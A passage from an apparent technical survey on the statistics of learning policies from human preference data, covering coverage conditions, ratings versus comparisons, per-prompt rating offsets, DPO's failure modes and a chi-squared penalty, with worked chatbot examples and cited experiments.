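All these measures assume that a utility underlies the judgements. The proof for pessimistic learning compares the learned policy with the comparator by measuring both against the reference and subtracting. This step fails if preferences are cyclic. For example, two policies can each beat the reference 60% of the time, but those win rates don't determine how often one beats the other.

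There may also be no best policy in the usual sense. Ye and colleagues and Huang and colleagues instead look for a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. Game theorists call it a minimax winner or a Nash policy. If three responses beat each other in a cycle with equal win rates, the minimax winner sends each of them a third of the time. (Ye and colleagues add a KL penalty to both sides of the game, which changes the exact solution.)

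Huang and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for the file to cover only the minimax winner. They construct two problems with the same data policy, each with a minimax winner whose largest density ratio is at most 2. Even if the learner knows that one of two preference models is correct, its policy has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on at least one of the problems, however large the file. This means that the strongest opponent beats the policy at least 53% of the time on average.

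A small example shows how this can happen. Judges compare the steps only with the link, and each wins half the time. A third response, a video, never appears in the file. There are two possibilities:

| Comparison | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps against link | 50% | 50% |
| Steps against video | 75% | 0% |
| Link against video | 0% | 75% |

Always sending the steps is a minimax winner under possibility 1, and always sending the link is a minimax winner under possibility 2. The steps and the link each make up half the file, so both policies have a density ratio of 2, but the file looks the same under both possibilities. Even the safest policy, which sends each of the three responses a third of the time, loses to some opponent 58% of the time. Bradley–Terry would exclude both possibilities, because a 50–50 split between the steps and the link would mean that they have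 equal utility and therefore do equally well against the video.

To get a guarantee, Ye and colleagues require coverage of the minimax winner against every possible opponent. Let P be a candidate model of win rates and P̂ the best-fitting one. Their coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates and all opponents π₂, of

( E[ P(winner beats π₂) − P̂(winner beats π₂) ] )² / E_pairs[ (P − P̂)² ].

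This coefficient has the same form as C_r², with win rates in place of utility differences and every opponent in place of one fixed reference. It requires less than coverage of every pair of policies, because one policy in each pair is always the minimax winner. The paper's pessimistic learner scores each policy by its win rate, minus the KL terms, against the worst-case opponent under the worst-case plausible model, and chooses the policy with the highest score. Its loss is at most a constant times √( coefficient × ln(number of candidate models/δ) / N ).

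In an appendix, Ye and colleagues relax the requirement so that the file need only cover one opponent, if that opponent is nearly as dangerous to the minimax winner as the most dangerous one under the pessimistic estimates. The bound then increases by the difference between the two. This doesn't help in the video example. Under possibility 1, the file covers the link, against which the steps win 50% of the time. But the learner can't exclude possibility 2, in which the steps never beat the video, so the bound increases by 0.5, ignoring the KL terms.

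Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee with a similar condition, for an algorithm that repeatedly improves its policy against its own current version. The learned policy must have a nearly best opponent whose chi-squared divergence from the data policy is at most some limit. Their error bound grows in proportion to that limit, so the amount of data needed grows with the limit's square. Their discussion gives a linear requirement, which doesn't follow from the bound as stated. They also derive a simpler but stronger condition, unilateral concentrability, which limits the product of two density ratios, one for the minimax winner and one for an arbitrary opponent. With the 70/25/5 data policy and a minimax winner that sends each response a third of the time, this product can reach 133, while the minimax winner's chi-squared divergence from the data policy is 1.8.

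How much this matters in practice depends on how far real preferences depart from a utility. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model and a general preference model from the same starting model and data. The general model was more accurate on reasoning questions (94.8% against 87.8% when both started from the larger of two base models), and the two were within two percentage points of each other on the other categories. This suggests that real preferences may contain cycles, but it isn't direct evidence, since a model that reads both answers together might be more accurate for other reasons.

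Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide the coverage they require for language models. They cite an RLHF training run in which the average density ratio between the trained and initial models exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one of which would supply the data for training the other. If that is the divergence of the trained model from the data policy, C is at least e⁴⁵⁶, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Numbers this large rule out a useful guarantee based on density ratios, with or without a utility. They don't determine the coefficient for a restricted class of models, and Ye and colleagues don't estimate it.

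## What changes when the data carry reward labels

All of these coverage conditions exist because a comparison carries no information about utility levels. To see how much this missing information matters, suppose people also rate every response in a comparison dataset on a numerical scale. The learner can then use either kind of label for the same responses.

In the original file of five evenly matched responses, judges compared A with B, B with C, and D with E 100 times each. If each rating equals the response's utility plus random noise with a variance of 2, the difference between two ratings has a variance of 4. The large-sample formula gives the same variance for one evenly matched comparison, so two ratings and one comparison are equally precise for a single pair.

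| Quantity | Variance from ratings | Variance from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| A against C | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| D against B | 0.03 | Infinite |
| E against B | 0.03 | Infinite |
| Level of A | 0.02 | Infinite |

To estimate the utility difference between D and B from ratings, the learner subtracts the average of B's 200 ratings from the average of D's 100. This works even though D and B never appeared together. Every response accounts for at least a sixth of the appearances, so no absolute coefficient exceeds 6, which is sufficient when the data are ratings. If the same file contained comparisons instead, it would have no relative coverage of D or E with B as the reference.

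Reward labels can also change the decision. In the version with ten extra D–B records, the pessimistic learner sent A, because ten comparisons left too much uncertainty about D's estimated advantage of 1.0 over B. Suppose the average ratings show the same gaps as before, with B's average at zero. With a penalty of two standard errors, the lower bounds are 0.73 for D, 0.52 for E and 0.32 for A, so the learner sends D. It needs no reference policy, because each bound is on a reward level rather than a difference.

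### A rating is a comparison with zero

In the electrical picture, a rating is a wire between a response and a common point whose utility is zero. A's 100 ratings connect it to that point with a resistance of 0.02, and B's 200 ratings connect it with a resistance of 0.01, so the path from A to B through the zero point has a resistance of 0.03, as in the table. The ridge term created similar wires, but the analyst chose their strength, whereas these wires come from labels. Measuring every policy against zero made the learner greedy when it had only comparisons, but with ratings, zero is a well-measured reference.

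We can compute the difference within each record from its ratings, but we can't recover the rating levels from the difference alone. If raters share a scale, ratings are therefore at least as useful as their differences.

But some raters may be harsher than others. Suppose a different person rates each record. Harshness lowers both ratings in a record by the same amount, so each record has its own zero point, connected to each of its two responses by a wire of resistance 2. The two wires in series have a resistance of 4, the same as one comparison. If the learner knows nothing about how harsh people are, the ratings give exactly as much information as the comparisons in the table, and D again has no connection to B. A rater who handled some A–B records and some D–E records would restore the link, because that person's harshness is the same in both.

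A learner that ignores harshness can be badly wrong. Suppose D is better than B by 1, but the people who rated the D–E records are harsher by 1 on average. D and B then get the same average rating, and more ratings from the same people won't change that. The variance of 0.03 would not reflect this error, because it measures only random noise.

### How a hard question can reverse a ranking

Questions can shift ratings in the same way. Customers with a difficult problem may give low ratings to whatever they receive. Lee and colleagues study this by writing the expected rating of a response as

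r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x).

Here f is the part the learner tries to model, and b, which the paper calls a nuisance, can be any function of the context alone. For example, b can represent a hard prompt, or a harsh rater if the same person rates all the responses to a prompt. The paper compares two ways of fitting f to the same numerical ratings. The pointwise method fits each rating separately. The differencing method fits the difference between two ratings in the same context, so b cancels.

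Their proof that the pointwise method can fail uses two contexts and two responses. In terms of the chatbot, suppose half the questions are simple password resets and half concern locked accounts. The steps are better than the link by 0.125 on both, but customers with a simple reset add 0.75 to any rating. The data policy sends the steps mostly to customers with locked accounts:

| Question | Share of responses that are steps | Rating of steps | Rating of link |
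|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reset | 25% | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| Locked account | 75% | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| Average for each response | 50% | 0.313 | 0.563 |

The link has a much higher average because it mostly went to customers who were easy to please. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Lee and colleagues give the learner two candidate functions, the true f and one that predicts the averages in the last row. The second function fits the ratings better, with a mean squared error of 0.105 against 0.281, so with 100 questions the pointwise method chooses it more than 99.9% of the time, however many responses each question has. The method then sends the link for every question and loses 0.125 on each.

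The differencing method needs only one question with both responses in the file. The averages imply that the steps are worse by 0.25, but the ratings for that question show they are better by 0.125. With at least two responses per question, 20 questions reduce the chance of error to below 1 in 10,000.

The pointwise method fails here because neither candidate can represent the difference between the two kinds of question. A learner that fitted a separate baseline for each question would avoid the mistake. For least squares with the same number of responses to each question, fitting these baselines is equivalent to differencing. Economists have long used the same technique on data that follow people or firms over time.

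### What the two methods guarantee

Lee and colleagues also prove error bounds for both methods. Suppose the file has N_x contexts with N_a responses each, giving N = N_x × N_a ratings. The learner chooses among M candidate functions, each with absolute value at most F. Ratings lie between −R and R, and their noise has variance at most σ². The misspecification ε is the smallest mean squared error of any candidate against the expected ratings, so it includes the error caused by b.

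The bounds apply to the squared error that remains after subtracting each context's average error under the data policy, which is the part that affects the choice of response. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

2ε + [ (22F² + 4FR)/N_x + 18σ²/N ] × ln(M/δ)

for the pointwise method, and at most

(8/3) × [ 7F²/N_x + (12σ² + 8FR)/N ] × ln(2M/δ)

for differencing.

The main difference is the term 2ε, which no amount of data reduces. Differencing removes this term because b, the only source of misspecification, cancels. Differencing also makes the FR term depend on N instead of N_x, so extra responses to the same questions reduce it. This helps when ratings vary much more between questions than the candidates do, so that R is much larger than F. The constants in the two bounds suggest that this second change helps only with six or more responses per question, though such constants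 are rarely tight.

A pessimistic learner's suboptimality is at most 2√(C − 1) times the square root of either bound, where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient from the chi-squared formula. Coverage therefore matters equally for both methods. But setting the penalty for the pointwise method requires knowing how large ε might be, and Lee and colleagues note that a worst-case guess can be much too crude.

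With utilities that are linear in d known features, neither method always wins. Up to logarithmic factors, the pointwise bound is

ε + ε_x d/N_x + ε_z d/N_x² + (ε_a + σ²)d/N + R²α₀²d/N²,

and the differencing bound is

σ²d_C/N + R²α_C²d_C/N².

ε_x and ε_a measure how misspecification distorts the fit between contexts and within them, and ε_z is a worst-case version. All three are zero if b is zero or the features can represent it. The number of feature directions that vary within contexts, d_C, is at most d. The two α terms measure how extreme a single data point can be. For the pointwise method, α₀²d bounds φ′Σ⁻¹φ, the feature-based measure of absolute coverage, for any response. For differencing, 2α_C²d_C bounds the corresponding quantity for the feature difference between two responses in the same context.

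### When one response is rare

One of Lee and colleagues' examples has a single context and a single feature, φ(A) = 1 + A, where A is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Suppose a short answer has a feature value of 1 and a long answer has a value of 2. Their utilities are then θ and 2θ, so the gap between them is also θ. If long answers are rare, α₀ stays close to 2, but α_C is

1 / √( 2p(1 − p) ),

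which is about 7 when p is 1% and about 71 when p is 0.01%. It grows without limit as p shrinks, so differencing can be arbitrarily worse conditioned than the pointwise method.

These constants appear only in the terms with N², which soon become small. But the bounds average the error over the data policy's responses, so an error about a rare answer hardly affects them. The error in the gap θ itself shows the problem more clearly. With 10,000 ratings, a noise variance of 1 and p = 1%, the pointwise method estimates θ with a standard error of about 0.01, because every rating of a short answer measures θ directly. The differencing method can estimate θ only from contrasts between short and long answers. Even if all the ratings belong to one large group, its standard error is about 0.10, ten times as large.

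The pointwise method has this advantage because it assumes that the level of the short answer equals the gap. If every rater is harsher by 0.1, that assumption fails, and the pointwise estimate of θ is too low by about 0.1 however many ratings there are. With 10,000 ratings, this bias adds about as much error as the extra noise from differencing. With a million ratings, the differencing estimate has a standard error of 0.01, but the pointwise estimate is still too low by about 0.1.

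Rare contexts have the opposite effect. In a second example, one feature marks an unusual context and the other distinguishes two equally common responses. As the unusual context becomes rarer, α₀ grows without limit while α_C stays at √2. Differencing removes the context feature, which doesn't matter for choosing a response.

### A simulation of the trade-off

Lee and colleagues test both effects in a simulation with 200 contexts and eight rated responses per context. The eight possible responses form two groups of four. Responses in the same group have equal utility, and the better group depends on the context. In each context, the data policy favours one group and samples from the other with only a small probability. A nuisance of adjustable size shifts all the ratings in a context. Its size is measured relative to the typical size of the utilities, so a value of 1 means the two are equally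 large.

The table shows the pointwise method's suboptimality minus that of differencing, so a positive number means that differencing did better.

| Chance of sampling the other group | No nuisance | Nuisance 0.5 | Nuisance 1 | Nuisance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.016 | +0.059 | +0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

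The first row has full absolute coverage but no useful relative coverage. The features vary in every direction across the file, and α₀ has its best possible value of 1. But all responses to a given question have the same utility, so the differences between their reward labels are only noise. The differencing method does no better than choosing at random, which would lose about 0.84. The pointwise method can still learn which group is better, because different contexts favour different groups and the linear model connects them.

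A 2% chance of sampling the other group nearly closes this gap. With no nuisance, the pointwise method still does better in all eight simulated problems, but its advantage is only 0.004. With a nuisance as large as the utilities, it does worse by 0.081. In this simulation, discarding the levels did little harm once the data contained a few informative contrasts, and keeping them could do much more. The balance might be different with less data or more features.

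The amount of variation within contexts doesn't reliably predict whether differencing will work. Lee and colleagues held the data policy fixed, with a 2% chance and no nuisance, and changed only which property of the responses determined utility. When utility depended on a property that varied freely within each group, both methods lost just 0.0003. The differencing method fell further behind as utility depended more on the property that rarely varied.

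Lee and colleagues used the data to choose between the two methods by fitting mixtures of them and keeping the mixture that best predicted differences on held-out contexts. Whenever the data included both groups, this performed nearly as well as the better method without requiring the size of the nuisance to be known. It failed in the first row because held-out differences from the same source can't be used to detect an error in a direction that never varies within a context.

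### Scores for language-model answers

The same question arises when a team trains a scorer on many rated answers to each prompt. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets and generated 1,000 answers to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Three published reward models rated the answers. Lee and colleagues then trained linear scorers on the small model's internal representation of each answer, a vector of 3,072 numbers. They used 800 prompts for training, with 2 to 512 rated answers per prompt, and had the scorers pick the best of the 1,000 answers to each of the remaining 200.

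With 512 rated answers per prompt, differencing had 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower suboptimality for the three reward models. Its advantage was clear for all three with 64 or more answers per prompt. Most preference datasets have two answers per prompt, so these results are weak evidence about them.

The experiment also doesn't show why differencing did better. Differencing may have helped because it removes the arbitrary per-prompt offsets of reward models trained on same-prompt preferences. Two of the three models come from a project that trains on preference data, so their ratings may contain such offsets. Human ratings might have smaller or larger offsets.

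Earlier comparisons of pairwise and pointwise training have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues cite gains from pairwise training in mathematical reasoning and in judging speech quality. But in experiments on Atari games, neither approach consistently led to better play.

### From differenced scores to win/loss labels

The differencing method learns from the difference between two numerical scores, not from a record of which answer won, so these results do not show that comparisons are better than ratings. If one answer gets a 4 and another a 1, the method learns that the gap is about 3. A judge who only picks the winner would give the same label whether the scores were 4 and 1 or 4 and 3.

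How much this matters depends on the noise in the ratings. If the noise variance is σ² in units of utility, a differenced pair of ratings has a variance of 2σ², while an evenly matched comparison has a variance of 4. The two are equally informative at σ² = 2, which is why the first table used that value. At σ² = 0.5, one differenced pair is worth four comparisons. The ratio is even larger for lopsided pairs, because win/loss labels lose precision as the utility gap grows and differenced ratings don't.

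The nuisance cancels from win/loss labels too. It is unknown whether the rest of the trade-off carries over, and Lee and colleagues leave the logistic case open. They ran one small test with win/loss labels, in which learned scorers guided a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. They derived the labels from numerical estimates of how often each reasoning step led to a correct answer. Linear scorers trained on win/loss labels solved 16 problems, against 15 for those trained on the estimates themselves, and small neural networks solved 13 against 10. Each method had only one search run, so these differences are too small to mean much.

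Differencing also removes only errors that shift both answers equally. Some raters use only the middle of the scale, which shrinks the differences between scores. A generous rater who gives two good answers the top mark hides the difference between them. If raters overrate long answers, the error depends on the answer, so it stays in the difference. For errors of this last kind, Lee and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a worst-case loss of order √(Cε) from misspecification, where C bounds the coverage coefficient, and this loss doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

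Judges who compare answers are biased too, for example by favouring whichever answer they read first. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) compares learning a policy from ratings with learning one from comparisons when people are biased and uncertain. If both kinds of feedback are equally biased and uncertain, comparisons have no provable advantage. The paper suggests that comparisons may have worked well in practice because people are less biased and uncertain when they compare than when they rate.

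This is compatible with the results on differencing, where the nuisance distorts ratings but not differences. Whether to collect ratings or comparisons therefore depends partly on how people err. If most of their error is a shift specific to the person or question, comparisons avoid it without any modelling. If raters are consistent, a team that collects only comparisons loses the reward levels, which automatically link responses that never appeared together.

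### When one label covers a whole conversation

People can also rate or compare whole conversations, and then the learner has to work out which messages deserved the credit. The earlier example, in which every conversation had one formal and one friendly message, follows a construction by Zhan and colleagues. In one world, each formal message is worth 1 and each friendly message 0. In the other, the values are swapped. Every conversation in the file is worth 1 in both worlds, so either conversation in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred. An always-formal policy earns 2 in the first world and 0 in the second. Any policy's values in the two worlds add up to 2, so in at least one world it earns at least 1 less than the best policy, which earns 2.

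Numerical ratings of whole conversations wouldn't help, because even a noiseless rating would be 1 for every conversation in both worlds. Rating each message separately would distinguish the two worlds after one conversation. The difficulty in this example therefore comes from giving a whole sequence one label, whether a rating or a comparison.

When the data policy chooses every step independently, a per-step ratio of C can produce a trajectory ratio of C^H. In the example from Zhan and colleagues' proof, the ratio is infinite because the comparator's trajectory never appears in part of the data.

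Per-step coverage can still be enough for a learner with comparisons of whole trajectories if the data policy chooses each action from the current state alone, the case that *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* analyses. For n pairs of trajectories with H steps each, utilities between 0 and 1 per step, and a largest per-step ratio of C, the suboptimality is of order

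H² √(C/n),

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the preference model. The algorithm looks for per-step utilities that explain the comparisons and make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the data policy. It then shifts the policy towards actions that still look good, and repeats. The data policy thus serves as the reference. The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the true per-step utilities, and that the learner's class of value functions can represent the result of looking one step ahead from any function in it.

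The same rate holds when each trajectory has a noisy rating of its total utility. The paper proves that with such ratings, the number of trajectories must grow as H⁴/ε² in the worst case, where ε is now the loss the learner will accept. The corresponding lower bound for data with a reward at every step is H³/ε², so replacing those rewards with one total raises the requirement by about a factor of H. Replacing totals with comparisons changes only the constants, but these may be large. Zhan and colleagues point out that the factor for uninformative pairs in their bound can grow exponentially with H when utility adds up over steps.

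The formal-and-friendly file violates the assumption about the data policy. If the state doesn't include earlier messages, a policy that flips a coin for each message will sometimes produce two formal or two friendly messages. Those conversations are worth 2 or 0, and comparing them shows which world is real. The data policy can avoid them while still using both orders only if its second message depends on its first.

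Utility is additive in Zhan and colleagues' example too, so additivity doesn't explain why the two results differ. But the guarantee does need additive utility. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* shows that if a conversation succeeds only when every step succeeds, a learner may need a number of rated trajectories that grows as 2^H, even when C is at most 2. With 20 steps, the learner would need at least 262,144 trajectories to bring its expected loss below 1/8.

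For language models, the main obstacle is probably the definition of the state. A model's next message depends on the whole conversation so far, so the state has to include that conversation. The data policy then meets the assumption automatically. But at the last step, the state and the action together are the entire conversation, so the per-step ratio equals the ratio for the whole trajectory. In the formal-and-friendly file, a friendly message never follows another friendly message, so the ratio for an always-friendly policy is infinite. Per-step coverage requires less than whole-trajectory coverage only if a short summary of the conversation contains everything that matters for the next message.

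## What direct training on comparisons requires of the data

A pessimistic learner fits utilities, builds a confidence set around them, and searches for the policy with the best worst case. For a language model, the last two steps are very hard to compute, and most teams skip them. Many teams also skip the first step and train the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss that raises the probability of each winning response relative to the losing one. The best-known such method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

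### How DPO turns comparisons into a policy

DPO starts from the usual objective with its KL penalty:

V(π) − β × KL(π, anchor).

For a known utility u, the policy that maximises this has a formula:

π(a|x) = anchor(a|x) × exp(u(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities in context x sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is out of reach for a language model. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the utility:

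u(x, a) = β ln( π(a|x)/anchor(a|x) ) + β ln Z(x).

The last term depends only on the context, so it is one more harmless c(x). Write h(x, a) for the first term, the policy's implicit utility. When the learner subtracts one response from another, Z(x) cancels:

u(x, a) − u(x, b) = h(x, a) − h(x, b).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this gap. DPO therefore chooses the policy that minimises

−Σ_i ln σ( h(x_i, winner) − h(x_i, loser) ).

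This is ordinary maximum likelihood, with log-probability ratios to the anchor in place of utilities. Here is the password question with β = 0.1 and an anchor that sends the steps 70% of the time, the link 25% and the joke 5%:

| Response | Utility | Anchor | Best policy | Implicit utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.60 | 70% | 82.0% | 0.016 |
| Link | 0.55 | 25% | 17.8% | −0.034 |
| Joke | 0.25 | 5% | 0.2% | −0.334 |

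Every implicit utility is 0.584 below the true one, so the differences between utilities are the same in both sets. So DPO learns only differences, like every other method that uses these labels.

The implicit utility h is also normalised. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of exp(h/β) under the reference policy must equal one. This doesn't affect the utility differences between responses, but it does mean that if training lowers the implicit utility of some responses, the probability they lose must go to others.

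### Where the missing probability can go

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this to show how DPO can fail. Their proof has one context and three responses. In terms of the chatbot, suppose the anchor also produced the file, and it sends the steps 70% of the time, the link 30% and the joke never. With β = 0.1, the failure takes four steps:

1. The best policy sends the steps 79.4% of the time and the link 20.6%.
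2. Multiply both probabilities by 0.905. They fall to 71.8% and 18.7%, which leaves 9.5% for the joke.
3. The implicit utilities of the steps and the link both fall by 0.01. They are still almost exactly right, and the gap between them hasn't changed at all.
4. The anchor never sends the joke, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

Song and colleagues assume that the implicit utilities themselves, not just their differences, are accurate on the responses in the data. Comparisons can't guarantee this, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. A policy that sends the joke 99% of the time can therefore fit the labels just as well.

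The infinite penalty is an idealisation, since language models give every answer some probability. If the anchor sent the joke once in a million times, the policy in step 2 would have a KL penalty of only about 0.1. But the loss would still not limit how often the policy sends the joke, because no comparison includes it.

Changing the loss function doesn't necessarily help. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, but Song and colleagues prove that it fails in the same way, because its loss also determines only the ratio.

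In one simulation, judges compared only 250 of 500 responses, and the policy could adjust each response's probability separately. During DPO training on 10,000 pairs, the average probability of the other 250 responses rose, although the comparisons gave no information about their utilities.

Shared features can make this movement useful. Song and colleagues give an example in which the compared responses have features (1, 0) and (½, ½), and a third response, which isn't in the file, has features (0, 1). The third response differs from the first by (−1, 1), which is −2 times the difference that the judges saw. The file therefore determines how good it is relative to the others. With weights of (1, 10), the utilities are 1, 5.5 and 10, and DPO rightly lowers the probability of both compared responses and raises that of the third. (The published proof has the weights as (10, 1), which would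 make the third response the worst.)

They state the condition for this example as coverage of the features themselves, which isn't enough in general. If the third response had features (1, 1), the two compared responses would still span every direction in feature space. But the third would differ from the first by (0, 1), and the comparison alone provides no information about that direction. The data needs relative coverage, as it did for utility models.

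### Covering every policy or only nearby ones

When does DPO have a guarantee? Write J(π) for the regularised objective, p for the trained policy, c for the best policy under J, and e for the true utility minus the implicit one. The trained policy is exactly the best one for its own implicit utilities, which gives

J(c) − J(p) ≤ E_c[e] − E_p[e].

This bound has the same form as the pessimistic learner's, but with the trained policy in the second position instead of a fixed reference policy. DPO therefore needs all-policy coverage, as a greedy learner does with reward data.

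Song and colleagues call this global coverage and require every density ratio to be at most some constant C. They prove that global coverage suffices, because the loss is then at most of order C times the root-mean-square error on the file. The three-response example shows that guarantees for DPO and IPO require it.

Global coverage is an unrealistic requirement for language models. With K possible answers, some answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so C is at least K. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences, so C would be at least 10³⁰ if each of them were a possible answer.

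Two-stage RLHF requires less data coverage than direct training. It first fits a utility model to the comparison data, then repeatedly samples answers from the policy being trained, scores them with the model, and updates the policy to increase the fitted utility minus the KL penalty. Song and colleagues show that if the fitted utilities lie between −R and R, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. The data therefore need to cover only policies within that bound, a condition they call partial coverage.

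In the three-response example, this method never sends the joke, because an anchor probability of zero times a finite exponential is still zero. The fitted utilities must be limited, because RLHF would fail on this example too if the model could give the joke an infinite utility. Song and colleagues consider this limit realistic because teams routinely clip or normalise the scores.

Partial coverage can still be demanding. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy's KL divergence can reach 20, and its density ratio can reach e²⁰, or about 485 million.

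To test whether sampling helps, Song and colleagues added one term to DPO. Their hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the file but also samples unlabelled answers from the current policy and uses them to penalise the KL divergence. It needs no further judgements. They trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the anchor |
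|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO lowered the average score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. These models are now old, but the theorems don't depend on them. HyPO still did worse than full RLHF on the summaries, so controlling the KL divergence probably explains only part of the advantage of sampling.

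### Why a KL penalty is not pessimism

RLHF and DPO both penalize KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy produced the data, this penalty helps keep the trained policy where there is data. But it is a weak safeguard, because KL divergence grows much more slowly than the uncertainty as the trained policy moves away from the reference.

Consider policies that always send the same response, and suppose the anchor is also the data policy. C is again the coefficient from the chi-squared formula, so the error bar on a policy's advantage over the anchor is proportional to √(C − 1):

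| Anchor's probability of the response | KL | C | √(C − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

From the first row to the last, the error bar grows a thousandfold, but the KL penalty grows only twentyfold. A β large enough to discourage the last policy would also stop the learner from making well-supported changes. Song and colleagues conjecture that for this reason RLHF with a KL penalty can't have a guarantee that depends only on the comparator's coverage.

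Huang and colleagues replace the penalty with one that does track the error bar. They add the chi-squared divergence, which is C − 1 up to a constant factor, so the policy maximises

V(π) − β × [ chi-squared(π, anchor) + KL(π, anchor) ].

The derivation then runs as it did for DPO. At the optimum,

u(x, a) = β φ( π(a|x)/anchor(a|x) ) + a constant for the context, where φ(z) = z + ln z.

The constant cancels again, so the new method, chi-squared preference optimization, is DPO with z + ln z in place of ln z, plus a limit on the gap for any pair. The KL term is there because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula for the utility then breaks down.

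For small z, φ behaves like the logarithm, but for large z it behaves like z. A large increase in probability therefore implies a much larger utility than it would in DPO. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Adding the chi-squared term reduces this limit to the order of 11.

### The guarantee that the chi-squared penalty buys

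Suppose there are M candidate policies, utilities lie between 0 and R, and the gaps in implicit utility are at most B. With a well-chosen β, Huang and colleagues prove that

V(c) − V(p) ≤ constant × B × exp(2R) × √( C_c ln(M/δ) / N ),

where C_c is the comparator's coefficient. This is a single-policy guarantee on plain value, without the penalty. It assumes that the anchor produced both responses in each pair and that the candidates include the best policy under the combined penalty.

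The anchor serves as the reference policy in the proof. The learner can lose to the comparator by underestimating the comparator's advantage over the anchor or by overestimating its own. If ε is the root-mean-square error on pairs, the second mistake is at most of order √C_p × ε, where C_p is the trained policy's coefficient. But the learner has already paid a penalty of order βC_p, and

√C_p × ε − βC_p ≤ ε²/(4β)

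whatever C_p is. So the trained policy drops out of the bound, as it did for the pessimistic learner. No fixed multiple of KL could do this job, because C_p can be exponentially large in the KL divergence.

The same penalty also counts about βC_c against the comparator, so β has to balance the two effects. The best β depends on C_c, which the team may not know. A single β that works for every comparator gives a bound proportional to C_c rather than to its square root.

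Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. Here is their example for a file of 1,000 pairs:

| Response | Anchor | True utility | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The learner considers only two utility functions, the true one and the fitted one. They differ only on the rare responses. Neither rare response appears in about 14% of such files, and the learner then has no evidence for choosing between the two functions. Suppose it picks the wrong one. It can't hope to find the good response, but it should at least do about as well as always sending the safe one. The formulas for the two methods give:

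| Penalty | β | Share of "rare and bad" | Loss against always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 |
| KL (DPO) | 0.145 | 3% | 0.030 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.003 |

At β = 0.05, DPO cuts the probability of the safe response from 50% to 4% and that of the filler to nearly zero. Every response in the file becomes less likely, which practitioners have also seen in real training runs.

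The middle row shows that a larger β prevents DPO's failure in this example, but it also keeps the learner too close to the anchor when its estimates are right. Take two responses that the anchor sends equally often, with a true gap of 0.1. At β = 0.145, DPO sends the better one only 67% of the time and loses 0.033. With a file of a million pairs, β could fall to about 0.072, but the loss would still be 0.020, because the safe value of β shrinks only with the logarithm of the file size. With the chi-squared term, β could be 0.0016 at that size, and the loss would be below 0.0001 in both examples. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no choice of β works for DPO.

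Their experiments show the same sensitivity. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes through the file | Chi-squared win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. The new penalty mattered when training ran longer or used a weaker anchor, which is when one would expect the policy to drift from the data.

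Later work mostly supports this account but limits it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but that the two penalties differ little if the candidate policies can't move far from the anchor. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) keeps the single-policy guarantee when the labels are randomised to protect the judges' privacy. However, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) constructs a case in which, for every β, the chi-squared policy does worse than sampling from the top-scoring fraction of responses. The chi-squared policy weights responses by their scores, so it puts too much probability on a response with a slightly inflated score. This result concerns choosing among responses with a given scorer rather than training on comparisons,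 but it suggests that the chi-squared penalty isn't the best form of caution for every kind of error.

### How the shape of the loss affects precision

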